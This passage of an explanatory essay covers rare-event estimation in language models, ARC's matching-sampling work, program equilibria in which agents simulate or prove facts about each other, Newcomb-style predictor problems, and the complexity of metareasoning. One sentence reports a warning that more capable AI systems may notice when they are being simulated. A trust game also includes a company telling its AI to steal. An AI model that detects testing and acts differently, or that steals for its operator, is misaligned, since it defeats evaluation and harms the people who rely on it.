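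The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) split the numbers the model calculates its scores from into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. It could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turned 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

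Both importance sampling methods, which are smarter ways of sampling, beat QLD. QLD beat the bell curve, which did barely better than giving every token the same estimate. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one chosen output is computationally infeasible, yet treating the output bits as random immediately gives a probability of 2^(−256).

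The ranking also depends on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton's score penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high, and gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Importance sampling often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true frequencies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that an agent in practice wouldn't have those frequencies. It also points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and reports that QLD tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

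Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one case in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for nine thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion. At each stage the method discards the cases below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies at random. It works on the model's internal numbers, which it draws from a fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on how good the fit is.

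When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest rival on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could win because it tends to overestimate. QLD might therefore suit an agent checking for a disaster, but perhaps not one that is harmed by every false alarm.

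### Matching sampling at equal cost

In 2025 ARC adopted a more general test, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every type of program has an estimator, and every program of that type an explanation of about its own length or less, that together meet three conditions for any ε:

- The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the program.
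- Its squared error is no larger than that of an average over 1/ε² random samples.
- It is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of the last condition. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles what it has seen. Suppose it estimates from its arguments that a program's average output is 0, then runs the program on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2^n unless it had an explanation for the pattern.

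An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC has the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the program and measures its average error over all such questions.

Some explanations would let the estimator do far better than sampling. ARC gives the example of a predicate that is true only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The predicate is true with probability 10^(−18), so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see it hold once. An agent that knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all. Each condition would then hold only about once, so a careful agent might do a hundred times as many runs, which is still practical.

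The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If one input in a billion makes all three true, the real probability is a billion times the estimate, and three million runs have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input.

Other programs allow little improvement. Suppose only 10 of a program's 100 input bits matter, and its answers on the 1,024 combinations of those bits follow no pattern. With time for 512 runs, sampling has a typical error of 2.2 percentage points. An estimator that has identified those 10 bits can check 512 different combinations and guess 50% for the rest, which halves the error to 1.1 points. This is why ARC asks only that estimators match sampling in general, but expects them to beat it on programs with a lot of structure.

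By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that could compete with sampling on several problems with random ingredients, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The most detailed results are for neural networks with random weights. Such a network passes its input through layers that each multiply a list of n numbers by a table of weights and apply a simple function to the results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output by passing cumulants from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs.

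Tracking each further order of cumulants takes about n times as much computation and reduces the average squared error by a factor of about n. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling when the number of layers is fixed, the required accuracy is high enough, and the layers' simple function is a polynomial. In tests with n = 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked four-way cumulants.

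They also tested it on rare events, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero when an event is rarer than one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, where sampling would need over six million runs to match it. It was more accurate than every other method tested until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

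These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current software, minor operations that hardly affect the count take up most of the running time, so an agent with a deadline in seconds would gain less. The networks were also random, whereas the programs an agent cares about usually come from a programmer or a training process. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, and they suggest the reason may be that their estimates are reliable only for random networks. Trained networks remain an open problem. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

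### Selected arguments

Whoever chooses the arguments that an estimator updates on can manipulate its estimate. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, half of them 1 and half −1, and the estimator estimates each term as 0 until it is shown that term's calculation. Someone who shows it only the calculations for the positive terms can raise its estimate to 50, although the true sum is 0 and every calculation is correct.

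Letting two sides argue doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 30 terms, ten equal to 2 and twenty equal to −1, so the sum is again 0. If one side reveals a 2 each time the other reveals a −1, the estimate after ten rounds is 10. It returns to 0 only when the estimator has seen all the terms. Christiano and colleagues show that for some infinite sums, a debate like this drives the estimate to infinity even though the true sum is finite.

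They reply that the estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that otherwise the agent must also consider why it is seeing these arguments and not others. An agent that picks terms at random, for example, has no reason to expect its estimate to be too high. They also think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities, such as sums in which large positive and negative parts cancel. They haven't proved this, and they concede that being wrong about it "would call into question the entire project".

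### Programs with no usable structure

The presumption of independence works well even when a program has no pattern for an explanation to describe. Suppose a function returns 0 or 1 with no pattern or bias. For every N above 100, more than 1% of its first N outputs should be 1. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is almost certainly true but probably has no proof, since a proof would have to use some structure in the function. A heuristic estimator can still assign it a high probability.

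The harder case is a program with structure that the analyst can't find. ARC's approach assumes that whenever a program does something a heuristic estimate makes very unlikely, there is a reason somebody could point out. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. The evidence for it is informal. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They graded their own arguments and had no formal rule for rejecting bad ones.

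Even if a reason exists, the agent may be unable to find it. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that no fast method can learn anything from the code except what the program outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that this would defeat any analysis of the finished code. It proposes watching the training process instead and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. It concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

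That answer doesn't help an agent that receives a finished program from a stranger. The agent can still run it on samples, because scrambling the code doesn't change the outputs, but it can then learn only about events common enough to appear in the runs it has enough compute for.

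## What if the program being evaluated is also evaluating the agent?

A scrambled program is hard to analyse, but its output doesn't depend on who is analysing it. When a program belongs to another agent and bases its answer on what the first agent will do, the first agent's computation can affect the answer it is looking for. If the first agent runs the program, the program may in turn run the first agent.

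### Two programs that simulate each other

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either defects, taking 1 for itself, or cooperates, giving 3 to the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect.

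Suppose each player writes a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. A program could reward cooperation by running its opponent and copying the result. This works against a program that always makes the same move. But if two copying programs meet, A runs B to see what B does, B runs A to see what A does, and neither ever chooses. A limit on nested calls would stop the loop, but the innermost program would return "unknown", and so would every program above it.

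The earliest solution, from the 1980s, compares the programs' code instead of running it. A program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But adding a single space to one copy makes both defect.

### Cooperating at random to end the loop

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that doesn't need an exact copy:

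1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and copy its move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one happens to take the first option and cooperates. The program that was running it copies the move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Every run has a probability ε of being the last, so a chain has 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs, counting the real program and 19 nested simulations. About one chain in a hundred is longer than 90 runs.

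A larger ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, a program with ε = 0.05 cooperates 5% of the time, and each time it does, it gets 0 instead of 1.

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Program's average payoff against a constant defector | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
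| 0.20 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The defector would still do better by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability p gets, on average,

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This payoff rises with p when ε is below 2/3, so the best reply is to always cooperate, which gives a payoff of 3.

Nearly all the computation in a long chain is wasted, because only the last run determines the outcome. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise two such programs from their code, work out that the chain must end in cooperation, and return that answer without running any simulations.

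### Searching for a proof

An agent can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies FairBot_k, a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot_k cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search always ends because only finitely many texts have at most k characters.

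Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if k is large enough, because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Defection may seem more likely, since each needs such a proof before it cooperates and neither seems to have a reason to go first. Critch reports having seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and none of them got it right at first.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be a statement in a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

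Here P is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. Anyone who reads the code can see that if P has a short enough proof, FairBot_k will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Ignoring the length limit for now, the system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true". The proof of Löb's theorem then uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if S is provable, then P is true":

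1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable.
3. Combining this with S gives a proof of P.
4. If P is provable, P is true, as the code shows.
5. So if S is provable, P is true. This is exactly what S says, so the system has now proved S.
6. Since S is provable, P is true.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem in which every proof has to fit within a length limit, k. The argument has to mention k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits to write. If describing a proof inside the system doesn't lengthen it too much, the whole argument grows only about as fast as the number of digits in k, far more slowly than k itself. When k is 10^100, for example, writing it takes only 333 binary digits.

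If k is too small for the proof to fit, both programs search to the limit and defect. Critch's theorem guarantees that they cooperate when k is above some threshold, but it doesn't say what the threshold is. If the limit is just below the length of the shortest proof, both programs run the whole search and each player gets 1 instead of 3. An anytime algorithm, by contrast, loses only a little when it is stopped slightly early.

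The two programs don't need the same code or the same limit on proof length. Critch proves that a wide range of programs cooperate with one another if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Both limits must be large enough, and each program must allow longer proofs for an opponent with longer code.

The outcome also depends on which proof the programs look for. Suppose each program searched for a proof that the other will defect, defected if it found one, and cooperated otherwise. By the same argument, both would defect. As Oesterheld points out to Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so the designer has to make the program look for a proof of the good outcome.

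### Simulation and proof compared

FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector if its formal system proves only true statements. The ε program cooperates with a defector a small part of the time. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network, while simulating the network only requires running it.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the two methods are compatible, in that the ε program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The ε program copies whatever its opponent does, so for FairBot, playing against it is much like playing against another FairBot.

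Both programs also cooperate with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when they could earn 4 by defecting. A program called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. The ε program sometimes cooperates with defectors, so Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only that the opponent defect with probability at least θ. With ε = 0.05, the ε program passes if θ is 0.95 but fails if θ is 0.99. If it fails, PrudentBot defects and the ε program nearly always copies it, so a test meant to identify unconditional cooperators prevents the two programs from cooperating with each other.

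### More players and more simulations

Oesterheld's original program runs into trouble with three players, because each run may now have to simulate two opponents. Let x be the chance that a run ever finishes. It finishes if it cooperates at once, or if both of the simulations it starts finish, so

x = ε + (1 − ε)x².

For ε below 1/2, the chance that the programs halt is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, that is about 5%, so they would run forever about 95% of the time.

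*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program chooses without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, and gives them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulation is then closer to the first number below ε, and none can go past it.

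The programs now finish with probability 1, but their average running time can still be infinite. Suppose there are three players and the twentieth number on the list is the first below ε. A program that simulates every earlier stage would start about 275 billion runs. Only 57 of those are different, three at each of 19 stages, so a program that stores and reuses results needs to do only those 57. Cooper and colleagues prove that with storage the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks, as long as the programs' own decision rules are fast.

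With a shared list, simulation can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. Many of these outcomes are bad for someone. A player may accept a poor deal only because the others' programs would leave it worse off if it refused.

Without a shared list, punishment can fail because the players don't catch a cheat at the same time. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate steals and the others cooperate, she gets 14 and they get nothing. If the other two each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever she does, but if only one of them does, the lawyer can't stop her.

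Suppose she steals three-quarters of the time. The other two simulate her with separate random numbers, so each may see a theft only three-quarters of the time, independently of the other. They both hire a lawyer in just 9/16 of cases, and she averages

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75.

That is more than the 10 she gets from cooperating. If the others punish her by stealing too, she still averages 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating.

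Sometimes an agent can do better by simulating another agent more than once. In another of their examples, a player can keep 3 dollars or send them to a partner, which doubles the money to 6. The partner either returns 4 and keeps 2, or keeps everything. Suppose the player simulates the partner once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. A partner that is greedy a quarter of the time receives the money with probability 0.75 and keeps 3 dollars on average when it does. Its expected payoff is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 it would get by always being fair. If the player instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same partner receives the money with probability 0.56 and averages only 1.69 dollars, and always being fair becomes its best policy. The partner doesn't simulate the player, so there is no loop.

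### Paying to simulate

Running another agent's program usually uses resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random choice.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI system manage it. If she trusts the company and it is honest, each makes $25,000. If she trusts it and it has told its AI to steal, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation she walks away, because the company would make more by stealing than by being honest.

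Now let Alice pay $7,000 to have a programmer test the AI. She hires it only if the test shows that it will be honest. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, the company steals with probability d and Alice sometimes tests and sometimes trusts it blindly. She will do both only if they are worth the same to her. In thousands of dollars,

25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7,

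so d is 7%. The company, in turn, must expect the same from stealing as from honesty. Honesty always earns it 25, and theft earns 150 if Alice doesn't test, so she must trust it blindly one time in six and test the other five. Alice then makes $16,250 on average and the company $25,000, where both would otherwise have made nothing.

In the earlier bet, the value of an exact answer came from fixed probabilities. Here the company adjusts its behaviour until the value of testing equals its price. If Alice treated the 7% as fixed, she might save the $7,000 and always trust the company, but then it would always steal.

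A lower price doesn't make her test more often, either. If testing cost $1,000, she would still test five times in six, but the company would steal only 1% of the time and her average profit would rise to $23,750. If testing cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk away, so the arrangement would no longer hold.

Even at $7,000, the game has a bad equilibrium in which the company steals so often that testing isn't worthwhile and Alice walks away. The option to simulate therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulation is cheap enough, the game nearly always has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any it has without simulation.

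### When the option to simulate does harm

Tuisov proved that free computation never hurts an agent on average, assuming that nobody else behaves differently because the agent has done the computation. That assumption can fail when others know that the agent can simulate them.

Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who might start a business together. If they do, each makes 100, and the second protects their money with a four-letter password. The first could try to steal the money by guessing the password. A correct guess would give the first person 200 and the second −10, but a wrong guess means prison and a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, a guess would almost certainly fail, so the partnership is safe. But if simulating the second person's choice of password takes the first little computation, theft becomes profitable. The second person foresees this and refuses to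 start the business, so neither makes the 100.

The option to simulate can also harm only the player who has it, even when simulation uses no resources. In the next game, the agent chooses a row, its opponent chooses a column, and each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the opponent does better with Left whichever row the agent picks, so the agent plays Down and gets 2. If the opponent knows that the agent will simulate it and play the best response, it can exploit this predictability by choosing Right. The agent then sees Right, plays Up and gets 1, while the opponent's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

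These results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated agent can't tell it from reality. In practice, a company could show Alice false code, or change the code after she has tested it. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that more capable AI systems may become better at noticing when someone is simulating them.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can even lose to an opponent that has much less computing power. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed such a problem in 2010, and the forum user cousin_it published it as *Example decision theory problem*, with the subtitle "Agent simulates predictor".

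In a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that one, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. In Drescher's variant, the predictor has less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's whole program, but it can work out some general facts about how the agent makes decisions. The agent has enough power to run the predictor and learn the forecast.

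Suppose the agent runs the predictor before choosing. If the forecast is "one box", the closed box already contains $1 million, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. If the forecast is "both", the closed box is empty, and taking both still gains the agent $1,000. So the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. The predictor can deduce this from how the agent uses the forecast, without simulating anything. It therefore forecasts "both" and leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that can't run the predictor, and whose code plainly takes only the closed box, gets $1 million.

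Philosophers disagree about whether the powerful agent has made a mistake. Some hold that taking both boxes is rational because the contents are already settled, and that the predictor rewards irrational agents. On that view, the agent should take both boxes whether or not it runs the simulation, so the extra computation does no harm. The computation does harm an agent that would have taken only the closed box without knowing the forecast, but takes both after calculating it. The harm comes from acting on the forecast, since an agent that calculated it and still took only the closed box would get the million.

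### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a way to keep the benefits of computation without falling into this trap. The agent thinks briefly, then chooses a policy, a rule for how to respond to whatever it learns later. After that it can compute as much as it likes, but it follows the rule. In Demski's version, the agent chooses the policy using the beliefs of a logical inductor that has run only briefly.

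In the box problem, the agent chooses its policy before it knows the forecast, but it may be able to see that the forecast depends on the policy. "Take one box whatever the forecast is" leads to a payoff of $1 million, while "take both whatever the forecast is" leads to $1,000, so the agent chooses the first policy. If it later runs the predictor and finds that the million is certainly there, it still takes only one box and leaves the extra $1,000.

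Under the policy, the agent can still respond normally to facts that don't depend on what others expect it to do, such as whether a large number is prime. If the agent in the table above had credibly committed to a policy of playing Down whatever it saw, its opponent would have chosen Left, and the agent would have received a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

It is hard for the agent to decide how long to think before choosing. If it stops too soon, it may not understand the problem or even realise that a predictor is involved. Its early probabilities may also be badly wrong, since logical induction guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. If it thinks for too long, it may work out the forecast before it has settled on a policy, and then taking both boxes looks better again. Long deliberation can also make its choice too complicated for a weak predictor to predict.

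No single stopping point suits every problem. Suppose one problem involves a predictor whose forecast takes 10,000 steps to calculate, and a second problem takes 50,000 steps to understand. An agent that always chooses its policy after 5,000 steps avoids knowing the forecast too early, but it will choose before it understands the second problem. If it waits for 60,000 steps, it will understand the second problem but may already know the forecast in the first.

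The agent could instead let its policy change slowly as it learns more. It would then keep a good policy for a long time, but could still abandon it once its slower reasoning caught up with the predictor. The agent also can't safely calculate the best stopping point for each problem, because that may require working out how the predictor behaves, which could reveal the forecast before the agent has chosen its policy.

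## Why can an agent not simply work out the best amount of effort?

Working out the best amount of effort is a problem even when nobody is predicting the agent. The calculation itself takes effort, so the agent has to decide how much of its budget to spend on it, and that decision takes effort too.

In the comparison of plans for the original bet, the agent already knew each plan's net gain. Suppose instead that calculating the net gains reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5. To decide whether the calculation is worthwhile, the agent would have to know how much it would improve the choice of plan, and finding that out might reduce the payoff by another 0.5.

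### The regress

Let P be the original problem, such as whether to accept the bet. If solving P takes effort, the agent must also decide how much effort to give it. Call this second problem F(P). It is often harder than P, because the agent must also consider the effort required by different ways of thinking about P and their likely results. The agent then has to decide how much effort to give F(P), which is the problem F(F(P)), and so on without end. In 1954, Savage considered treating calculation as one more act for the agent to choose, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

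An agent can act despite the regress, because a program always begins with some instruction that it carries out without first considering whether to. But the result is hard to justify. If an agent doesn't find the best action because that takes too much effort, why would it find the best amount of effort? Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* uses the regress to question whether optimizing is enough to make a choice rational.

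Economists who model the effort of thinking usually study only P and F(P). The economist Leif Johansen wrote in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." Stopping at F(P) works well if less is at stake at each level than at the one below. In the earlier example, where each second of delay reduced the value of the result by 0.04, the best stopping time was 9.16 seconds, but an agent that guessed 12 lost only about 0.015. It would have lost more than that by thinking for another 0.4 seconds about when to stop.

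The stakes don't always shrink, though. A program that evaluates a predicate may produce nothing until it finishes, so an agent that stops it a second early gets no answer.

An agent that meets many similar problems could also find a good amount of effort by trial and error, without calculating it. This works only if the best amount stays about the same from one problem to the next and the agent has enough problems to learn from.

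Philosophers have mostly tried two other replies. One is to ask less of a rational agent, as Simon's satisficing does. The other is to judge behaviour by the deliberation that produced it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls these the "way of weakening" and the "way of indirection".

### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether a theorist can describe a bounded agent as an optimizer without contradiction. In one example, an agent chooses between option 0, which pays $100, and option 1, which pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so a correct description has to include its uncertainty about the payoff.

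The description must then include ways of reducing that uncertainty, such as running a primality test. The agent may not know how long the test takes, so it might buy a book of algorithms first. Each new option adds uncertainty, and the description must then include ways of reducing that too.

Lipman calls the set of basic actions D₀. D₁ adds procedures that compute something about those actions before choosing one, D₂ adds procedures that also investigate the procedures in D₁, and so on. The theorist needs a set that already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the set's members. Such a set is a fixed point, because expanding it again adds nothing.

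Even infinitely many expansions may not be enough. Let D_ω contain everything in D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. Suppose a procedure does a computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then level 1, then level 2, and so on without end. It eventually goes above the level of any numbered set, so it isn't in any of them and therefore isn't in D_ω. But the agent could follow this procedure, so the theorist has to add it and continue expanding from there.

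Lipman proves that the expansion stops at some ordinal, a type of number that extends counting past infinity. Each procedure has a limited number of possible histories, where a history is a finite sequence of computations and their results. If the sequence of levels is long enough, no procedure has enough histories to reach the end of it, so every procedure already belongs to some earlier level.

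An agent with this complete set of options chooses the one that looks best to it. That choice also settles whether to think more, because thinking more was one of the options. Lipman opens his paper with Savage's question about whether a theory that allows for the effort of thinking would "entail paradox", and answers that it need not.

The proof makes two main assumptions:

- Each computation can depend on only a limited number of aspects of the agent's uncertainty. The limit can be infinite, but without one there would be more computations than any set of possible states could account for, and no fixed point would exist.
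- Adding options to the description doesn't change how the agent sees the options that were already there. Lipman considers this reasonable because the theorist adds them, not the agent.

This result ends the regress for the theorist but doesn't give the agent a method. The proof doesn't construct the complete set, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, even if they are inaccurate. If the agent in the example wrongly believes that every primality test takes a year, it may guess without testing and still have chosen the best option according to its beliefs. Lipman also points out that no procedure can remove all uncertainty about itself.

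### Dividing time among several problems

An agent that stops the regress at F(P) may still be unable to solve F(P). Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three common versions of this problem are hard, even for an agent that knows exactly how its computations work or how likely each result is.

In one version, the agent has several anytime algorithms working on different problems and has to divide a fixed amount of time among them. Conitzer and Sandholm's example is a newspaper company that plans delivery routes in three cities overnight. It knows how much money each extra hour of planning would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending them all on the third city, so one more hour can change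 the whole plan.

Exact evaluation creates the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has ten hours and three programs that are worth nothing until they finish. One takes six hours and is worth 10, and the other two each take five hours and are worth 7 apiece. The six-hour program has the highest value per hour, but running it leaves too little time for either of the others. Running the two five-hour programs instead is worth 14. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. It is NP-complete, and Conitzer and Sandholm use it to prove that dividing time among anytime algorithms is NP-complete too.

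Their proof establishes only weak NP-completeness, so the problem may be hard only when the numbers in it are very large. If time comes in whole steps, the agent can find the best way to divide it among the problems by considering one problem, then two, then three, and so on, storing the best total for every amount of time. With 20 problems and 300 one-minute steps, this takes about 900,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. The method would take far too long if the number of steps were 30 digits long.

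The problem is also easy if every algorithm has diminishing returns throughout its run. The agent can then give each step to the algorithm that would improve most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm say that real algorithms often don't meet this condition. Many have a setup phase that produces nothing, and some stall, then improve quickly again after switching to a new search method.

### Choosing what to test

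In Conitzer and Sandholm's next problem, the agent must pick one of several actions with limited time to evaluate them. For example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging at a site with no metal is worth 0.

| Site | Chance of metal | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

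The tests for silver and copper are always right. The gold test is right 14 times out of 15, whether or not there is gold. It comes out positive 17.5% of the time, and a positive result raises the chance of gold to 2/3, which makes digging there worth 3.33.

Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. With five units of time, the best plan is to test for silver first. If the result is positive, silver is worth 3 and only gold could be better, so the robot should test for gold. The expected value is then 0.175 × 3.33 + 0.825 × 3 = 3.06. If there is no silver, the robot should test for copper, for an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The average of the two cases is 2.28.

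| Plan | Time used | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 1.50 |
| Test copper only | 2 | 1.75 |
| Test gold only | 2 | 1.82 |
| Test silver only | 3 | 2.00 |
| Test silver, then gold whatever the result | 5 | 2.23 |
| Test silver, then copper whatever the result | 5 | 2.25 |
| Test silver, then gold if positive or copper if negative | 5 | 2.28 |

With three sites, the robot can compare every plan. But a plan must specify the next test after every possible series of results, so a plan for 20 yes-or-no tests can involve more than a million choices. Just writing it down could take too long, so Conitzer and Sandholm ask only which action to evaluate first.

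Even that problem is NP-hard, and it remains so when each action allows at most one test with two possible results and every action turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The proof uses cases where the agent can stop as soon as it finds an action worth 1. The agent therefore needs the set of tests that fits the time limit and is most likely to find such an action, which is another knapsack problem.

### Choosing which question to ask

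In the last of the three problems, the agent has to work out what situation it is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A mistake would destroy the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain.

The agent can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen for it to land, or look for a way around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. This is worth 1/3 on average. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something, which can't identify the gap alone but shows which test to do next. If it hears the object land, it should check whether it is indoors. Otherwise, it should look for a way around. This plan is worth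 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests is worth only 1/3.

So the best first question depends on how many more the agent can ask. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that planning the questions is NP-hard even if each question has only one possible answer in a given situation. If the answers can vary at random, as they do for the robot, the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much more.

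### What these hardness results mean

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" quickly, meaning in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. Whether every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which was still open at the beginning of December 2026.

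NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method can ration an agent's effort perfectly in every case unless P equals NP. It doesn't by itself prove that the agent would need exponential time.

Many running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential. A method that takes 2^√n steps is one example, and it would still need about 10^30 steps for a problem of size 10,000.

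The results are also about solving the worst cases perfectly. Conitzer and Sandholm say they aren't arguing against metareasoning, and suggest looking for methods that are usually fast or nearly optimal.

### When metareasoning is only a little harder

Lin concludes that, for an agent that plans while it acts, finding the best times to stop and think is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end.

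In this model, each instruction the planner runs is one unit of thought. At every moment the agent either lets the planner run one more instruction or takes the action the planner currently recommends. Its best choice depends on the state of the world and the internal state of the planner. To find the best policy, one can run the planner until it finishes, record every internal state, pair each of these with every state of the world, and solve the resulting metalevel decision process. With 1,000 states of the world and a planner that takes a million steps, there are a billion pairs, though the number grows only in proportion to the planner's running time.

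This is consistent with Conitzer and Sandholm's result. Lin's agent has a single planner that always goes through the same steps, so the agent only has to decide when to run it. A robot with 50 sites has to choose which one to test. Each site may be untested, positive or negative, which gives about 7 × 10^23 possible states of knowledge. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is impractical with that many states.

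The result is little use to a planning agent either, for three reasons that Lin gives:

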